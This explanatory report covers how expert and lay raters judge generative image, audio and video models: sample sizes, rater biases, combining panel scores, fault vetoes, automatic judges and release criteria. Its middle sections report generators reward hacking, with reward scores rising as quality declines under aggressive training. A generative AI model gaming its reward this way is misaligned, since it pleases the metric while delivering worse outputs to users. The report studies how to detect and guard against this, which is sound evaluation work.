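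Repeated judgements of the same items can quickly lose value. In *Diffusion-DRF*, 16 annotators each judged the same 600 pairs of videos for how well they followed the prompt. Of the 9,600 judgements, 54% were ties. The trained model won 63% of the rest, with a 95% interval of 56% to 70% after allowing for repeated annotators and prompts. About 180 independent judgements would give an interval that wide. The annotators agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha 0.72), so another opinion on the same pair added little. Using more than the study's 200 prompts would probably have helped more than adding annotators.

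The music test by Wang and colleagues was much smaller, with seven listeners and 52 judgements. Their significance test of the 69% win rate gave p = 0.008, but it treated the judgements as independent. The interval that allowed for repeated listeners and captions ran from 48% to 89%, which includes 50%, or no preference. About 20 independent judgements would give an interval that wide.

The problem also occurs outside music. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, ran simulations based on safety ratings of chatbot conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the analysis ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when it accounted for this. They recommend having more people rate each item.

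Three other things can raise the number of judgements needed:

- **Ties.** If 54% of answers are "no preference" and the analysis leaves them out, 170 decided judgements require about 370 in total, before allowing for repeated raters.
- **Prompts.** The calculation doesn't allow for differences between prompts. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reports that with few prompts, conclusions could easily flip depending on which ones the researchers happened to choose. It is better to spread 690 judgements over 200 prompts than over 30.
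- **Changes between checkpoints.** Testing whether the gap between the panels grew by 15 points from one checkpoint to another involves four win rates instead of two. That takes about 340 independent judgements per panel at each checkpoint. Using the same raters at both removes their constant leanings, which helps. Ten pairs per rater at each of the other checkpoints can sketch the curve but won't settle small differences.

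Lay judgements are cheap enough to make these numbers practical. The raters in *ATune* received $15 for 60 pairs. At that rate, the 88 preference choices would cost about $22 per person, or roughly $500 for a panel of 23, plus pay for the time spent marking faults. Recruiting 23 experts is harder. If experts have little time, 33 of them judging ten pairs each would do as well in the main test.

### Common mistakes

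Many of these mistakes leave signs that an analyst can look for, including in a study that somebody else ran.

| Mistake | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Using developers or their friends as raters | They favour the trained model more than outsiders do on the same pairs |
| Coaching only one panel | Its members agree unusually well, even on matters of taste |
| Rating only the final or best checkpoint | There is one win rate per panel and no curve |
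| Giving the panels different items | The gap shrinks when the analysis keeps only shared items |
| Leaving loudness or length unmatched | The louder or longer output wins more often at every checkpoint |
| Letting the panels use different equipment | The gap shrinks among raters with similar screens or headphones |
| Asking about faults too early | Preferences shift after the first fault question |
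| Treating all judgements as independent | The interval widens sharply when the analyst resamples whole raters |
| Removing raters who disagree with the majority | The result changes when they return |

Studies often use raters close to the project. Han and colleagues used only one annotator in their human evaluation, and that person was one of the paper's authors. For *FestDPO*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 collaborators, lab members and friends to rate a new way of training image generators. They hid which method had made each picture and shuffled the positions, and average ratings differed by at most 0.06 points out of 5 between positions. All 15 annotators gave the new method their highest average rating. The method may well be better, but people who know the researchers might guess which pictures came from the new method. Adding a small panel of strangers would help rule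 out this source of bias.

Coaching raters is harder to recognise as a mistake because it is good practice in ordinary annotation. For *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), annotators studied examples and agreed on scoring criteria before rating images, and the researchers kept refining the guidelines during the work. This makes labels more consistent, but in a study comparing experts with crowdworkers, it could hide a real difference between the two panels even if everyone is coached equally.

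The simplest mistake is to treat one panel's verdict as the truth. The emotional-speech study by Wang and colleagues used ratings from 20 native speakers as the ground truth for whether training had exploited the reward model. Such a panel can confirm the faults its members hear, but they may all miss others.

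## Using both panels' ratings in training and release decisions

When expert and lay panels disagree, a developer still needs a single reward for each output in training and a yes-or-no decision before a release. Averaging the two panels' marks gives a single number, but it can hide the disagreement.

| Portrait | Lay mark | Expert mark | Average | Fault marked by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | None |
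| Glossy | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | Waxy skin |

The glossy portrait has the higher average, so a generator trained on the average would learn to make more portraits like it. Changing the weights doesn't help much. The glossy portrait still wins whenever lay marks count for more than 40% of the total. Below that the plain one wins, but the experts also get more say on matters of taste, such as whether a landscape should be muted.

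Developers have found four ways to avoid a simple average, and some of them can be combined.

### Keeping the scores separate

For AudioEval, Wang and colleagues built Qwen-DisQA, a model that predicts the two panels' ratings separately. It processes a prompt and a sound clip with one shared language model that accepts audio. Ten small final layers, called output heads, each predict one panel's ratings on one of the five questions.

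Each head gives a probability for every mark from 1 to 10. In training, the target is the spread of the panel's three marks, and the model minimises

0.8 × (mismatch between predicted and actual spread) + (predicted average − actual average)²

added up over the ten heads. The spread is useful because an average can hide disagreement within a panel too. Expert marks of 2, 8 and 8 have the same average as three marks of 6, but the low mark may come from the only expert who heard a click.

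On 420 test clips, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.726 with the experts' marks and 0.708 with the lay raters', which means they accounted for about half of the variation in marks between clips.

Separate scores let a developer change how much weight each panel gets without collecting new ratings, for example to favour experts in a tool for sound designers. They also show which clips the panels may disagree on. But the gap between two predictions is less reliable than either prediction if their errors are largely independent, so a developer should have people check the clips with the largest gaps. The expert heads also learned from only three people's ratings. And Wang and colleagues tested Qwen-DisQA on finished clips without training a generator on it, so we don't know whether either score would stay accurate under overoptimisation.

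Training on separate expert and crowdworker scores still requires a rule for combining them, but developers can choose that rule later, which helps if they don't yet know who will use the product.

### Teaching ordinary annotators what to penalise

A developer can also put expert knowledge into the instructions and have a larger group of annotators apply it. *HPSv3++* (2026), which presents a successor to the reward model HPSv3, did this for about 185,000 prompts, with six generated images per prompt. Annotators chose the best and worst of the six twice, once by how well the images matched the prompt and once by aesthetic quality.

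The instructions for judging aesthetics listed common faults, including over-smoothed skin, malformed bodies, repeated background patterns, unreadable text and busy, meaningless detail. Raters had to treat serious structural errors as worse than a slight AI look, and could not choose a picture with an obviously broken structure as the best.

Such instructions take little effort to use once written, and they directly address faults that lay raters overlook. But they can't cover faults nobody has thought of, and a generator may develop new ones during training. They also decide in advance how much each quality counts. An annotator who prefers the picture with smoother skin has to set that preference aside, so the votes no longer show what untrained viewers like.

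The automatic filtering that followed may have undone some of the benefit. The researchers checked every label against two automatic judges, HPSv3 and a general-purpose model, and discarded it if both disagreed with the annotator. Automatic filtering cut the aesthetic pairs from about 164,000 to 117,000. Many of the discarded labels were probably careless. But if both judges give higher scores to smooth skin, the filter also removes the votes of annotators who followed the instructions and rejected it. It would be safer to send pairs on which both judges disagree with the annotator to an expert.

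Twelve annotators compared pictures for 100 prompts from two versions of the image generator Qwen-Image, one trained with HPSv3++ and the other with HPSv3. They preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. That is a large lead, but the annotators judged prompt matching and visual quality together, so it doesn't show whether the skin looked less waxy. The comparison also didn't include Qwen-Image without this extra training.

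The new reward didn't prevent reward hacking either. *HPSv3++* reports that both rewards became more prone to it under aggressive training, and that the visible difference between them shrank under gentler training. Automatic scores were mixed after 500 steps of training another generator, FLUX.1-dev. Training with HPSv3++ gave a higher score than training with HPSv3 on a test of whether pictures contained the requested objects (0.903 versus 0.825), but a lower score on a broader measure of how well pictures matched their prompts (0.246 versus 0.263, down from 0.271 before training).

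### Training on one deliberate taste

A developer may decide to follow the taste of a small, chosen group rather than represent everyone. Krea, which makes image-generation tools, did this with FLUX.1 Krea, the generator that followed unusual requests comparatively well in Guo and colleagues' tests. Krea and the German company Black Forest Labs released it on 31 July 2025, according to The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*.

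Krea argued that pooling many people's votes works for anatomy or lettering, where there is a right answer, but that mixing different tastes in style satisfies nobody. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the team first trained the generator on hand-picked images and then on its own preference data. Krea found that fewer than a million carefully chosen examples worked better than larger sets of mixed quality. It said public preference data tended to introduce symmetry, soft textures and bland compositions.

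Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the result "opinionated" and says it avoids oversaturated textures. It also says that the generator matched FLUX1.1 [pro], one of the company's closed models, in human preference tests, but doesn't describe the raters or give the number of comparisons. If the claim is right, a generator can follow one taste without becoming unpopular.

For its next generator, Krea 2, the company kept its in-house judges but aimed for a wider range of styles. Lee, Millon and colleagues report in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that fine-tuning on a small set of chosen images helped with the strong saturation and texture problems of earlier checkpoints. Preference training followed, and its final stage used only votes from in-house annotators who knew the model's strengths, weaknesses and quirks.

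The last stage of Krea's training was reinforcement learning with four rewards: general attractiveness, matching the prompt, rendering text, and avoiding artefacts and broken structure. Krea added the artefact reward because training on attractiveness and prompt matching alone could produce pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs. Like ArtifactReward, described earlier, this reward trains the generator to avoid faults that the other rewards miss.

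In-house annotators have an advantage over crowdworkers and outside artists because they have seen the same generator fail many times. But they may also have grown used to its style or share their colleagues' ideas about what looks good. This is acceptable in training if the company wants the product to reflect its own taste, but it makes the annotators poor judges of whether the product has improved.

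These are a company's accounts of its own products. Lee and colleagues report that Krea 2 ranked among the top ten image generators on a public leaderboard, but we can't tell from that rank how much the annotators or the artefact reward contributed. *Training Krea 2* (Lee, 2026), a write-up of a conference talk, explains the reinforcement-learning stage but gives no measured improvement.

Training towards a single taste can also narrow the output more than intended. Krea trained a separate model to expand users' short prompts and found that it tended to produce one safe style. The company added a reward for variety, but the images still quickly became more alike when that reward's weight was too low.

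### Keeping mass votes and guarding against their weaknesses

Arena is a website where users vote on pairs of outputs without knowing which models made them. For *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained a reward model on about five million of these votes, after removing those of careless voters. The researchers work for the company that runs Arena.

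To make colour and contrast harder to exploit, they randomly changed each image's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% while training the reward model. They also shifted its hue slightly and added faint noise. They kept the vote the same so that the model would rely less on tiny differences in colour.

This probably does little about larger differences. In the invented colour example, random changes of 5% would blur the reward's upward trend without reversing it. None of the published comparisons tests this step separately.

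Training FLUX.2-dev, a large open image generator, on the votes alone kept raising the reward, but quality soon levelled off and then declined, mainly because the pictures left out more of what the prompt requested. Ban and colleagues therefore added two checklists for each prompt, one for requested content and one for unwanted additions. An AI model answered the checklist questions during training.

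They then examined 205 failures of the resulting generator and found two recurring faults. It added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it made pictures look like photographs when the prompt asked for another style. They had the same AI model look for both faults and used its answers as a veto:

reward = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference reward, scaled so that the average output gets 0, and v is 1 if the detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A faulty picture loses any positive preference reward, but there is no bonus for a clean one, so the generator can't raise its reward just by passing the detector's check.

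Suppose the glossy portrait has a z of 1.2 and the plain one 0.3. A veto for waxy skin would lower the glossy portrait's score to 0, below the plain one's. But a clean, dull portrait with a z of −0.5 would still score lower than the glossy one. In training, this kind of veto removes the reward for appealing faults without banning them.

The next table shows how often two AI judges preferred the trained generator's picture to the original generator's, over 1,000 prompts.

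| Training of FLUX.2-dev | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes alone | 51% | 42% |
| Votes and checklists | 64% | 56% |
| Votes, checklists and veto | 63% | 57% |
| The same, with fault checks as an added score | 53% | 47% |
| Average of the second and third generators | 66% | 57% |

*Each row is the best of five checkpoints, chosen on the same prompts by Gemini, which may flatter its figures slightly.*

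Most of the improvement came from the checklists. Adding the veto left the overall win rate about the same, but more of the wins came from clean text and from matching the prompt. Rewarding the generator for passing the fault checks was much worse than leaving the checks out. The generators trained with and without the veto failed on largely different prompts, and averaging their weights gave the best result.

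Training the reward model on more votes also raised Gemini's win rate. With the checklists in place, the rate was 54% with 10,000 votes, 61% with 100,000 or 500,000, and 64% with the full set. These gains don't show that the extra votes corrected any fault that Arena users in general overlook.

The human evaluation used new blind votes on Arena. Training with the veto raised FLUX.2-dev from 1,133 to 1,202 points, so people would choose the trained version over the original about 60% of the time. The version trained without the veto reached 1,190, and the 12-point difference is within the margin of error. A second generator, Ideogram-4, rose from 1,204 to 1,224 without a veto, a win rate of about 53% over the original.

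This is good evidence that the training pleased Arena users, though it comes from one training run per version. It can't show whether photographers would have objected, because the same kind of voters supplied both the reward and the final test. The two detectors didn't look for over-strong colour or waxy skin. To cover those faults, a developer could have experts examine a sample of the trained generator's output, then build detectors for the faults they find.

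### What a veto costs when experts raise false alarms

An expert who vetoes good outputs also does harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 outputs have a real fault. Each expert flags 80% of the faulty outputs and 10% of the good ones, and the experts make their mistakes independently.

| Who has to mark the fault | Faulty outputs vetoed, of 100 | Good outputs vetoed, of 900 | Share of vetoes that are wrong |
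|---|---|---|---|
| The only expert | 80 | 90 | 53% |
| Any one of three | 99 | 244 | 71% |
| At least two of three | 90 | 25 | 22% |
| All three | 51 | 1 | 2% |

Most of a single expert's vetoes are mistakes, because good outputs outnumber faulty ones nine to one. Requiring two of three experts to agree on a veto catches more faults and loses fewer good outputs than relying on one expert. Letting any one of the three veto an output would catch about ten more faults but lose about 219 more good outputs. That is worthwhile only if letting a fault through is at least 23 times as bad as losing a good output.

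Real experts will gain less from voting together, because people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Three portrait photographers may all mistake deliberate soft focus for waxy skin. Faults with a checkable answer don't need a vote, because someone can check every output that any of the three experts flags, which is only 343 of the 1,000.

False alarms do more harm in training if they fall mostly on one style, because the generator then learns to avoid that style even when a user asks for it. Ban and colleagues guarded against this by first checking whether the apparent fault was a fault for the given prompt. A photographic look, for instance, is a fault only when the user wants something else. Without this check, the win rate of the generator with the veto, as judged by Gemini, fell from 63% to 56%. When they used PickScore instead of the Arena reward, removing the check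 hardly changed the win rate, so its effect evidently depends on the reward.

### Whether an automatic judge can replace the experts

Experts can't listen to every clip that a generator produces in training, so something automatic has to extend their judgement. The AudioEval results suggest that it can, once experts have rated enough examples. These are the correlations with the experts' marks for sound quality:

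| Judge | Single clips | Averages per generator |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobox-Aesthetics, unchanged | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| An older audio model, trained on AudioEval | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-DisQA, trained on AudioEval | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The unchanged judge was fairly good at ranking generators but poor at judging individual clips. A developer who tested it only on whole generators might think it good enough to use in training, although training depends on telling one clip from another. Qwen-DisQA did much better, but only after it was trained on both panels' ratings of 3,360 clips. It applies the judgement of three experts to new clips, so it might miss faults they never heard. It might also do worse on songs, because the training clips were general sounds.

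General-purpose AI models are riskier substitutes for human raters. Lee and colleagues found that these models often missed extra fingers and distorted text, which people notice at once. Huo and colleagues found that the AI speech judges they tested favoured louder copies of the same clip, as lay listeners tend to.

Ban and colleagues' two judges disagreed on whether training on a single reward had helped. With the Arena reward, the trained generator's win rate was 51% under Gemini and 42% under GPT-5.4. With PickScore, the rates were 46% and 52%. Neither judge was consistently closer to human voters. For the best version of FLUX.2-dev, the win rate was 66% under Gemini and 57% under GPT-5.4, while the Arena scores imply about 60%. For Ideogram-4, the rates were 55% and 62%, while the Arena scores imply about 53%. The comparison with human voters is rough because the Arena scores come from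 matches against many generators.

A developer can find out what an automatic judge misses by giving it the planted faults from the two-panel study and calculating its d′ for each type of fault. A judge that detects clipping as well as the sound engineers did can take over that check, even if it can't detect flat phrasing. The developer should repeat the test during training, because the generator may learn to produce faults that the judge doesn't recognise.

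Experts then need to hear a random sample of the clips the judge passed, as well as those it flagged, because the flagged clips alone can't show how many faulty ones it missed. Suppose it flags 50 of 1,000 clips, and experts find faults in 4 of 200 clips sampled from the rest. The judge has probably missed about 19 faulty clips among the 950 it passed.

### Deciding on a release

A release decision needs fresh ratings from people who did not supply the training reward. It also needs separate conditions for the two panels, because a high lay score could otherwise make up for a serious fault, as it did for the glossy portrait. A developer might require that

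- lay users prefer the new version to the current one;
- faults that experts mark and a second check confirms are no more common than in the current version;
- the new version still follows requests for unusual styles.

Suppose lay users choose the new version 60% of the time, but experts confirm waxy skin in 12% of its portraits, up from 5% before. The new version meets the first condition but fails the second. Chance would rarely produce an increase that large with 200 portraits from each version, but it easily could with 50.

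The developer can then fix the skin, release an earlier checkpoint, or show lay users the fault and ask them to choose again. If most still prefer the new version, the decision depends on whom the product is for. For any product, the developer should decide how many confirmed faults would block the release before seeing the results, because a 60% win rate makes it tempting to accept a 12% fault rate.
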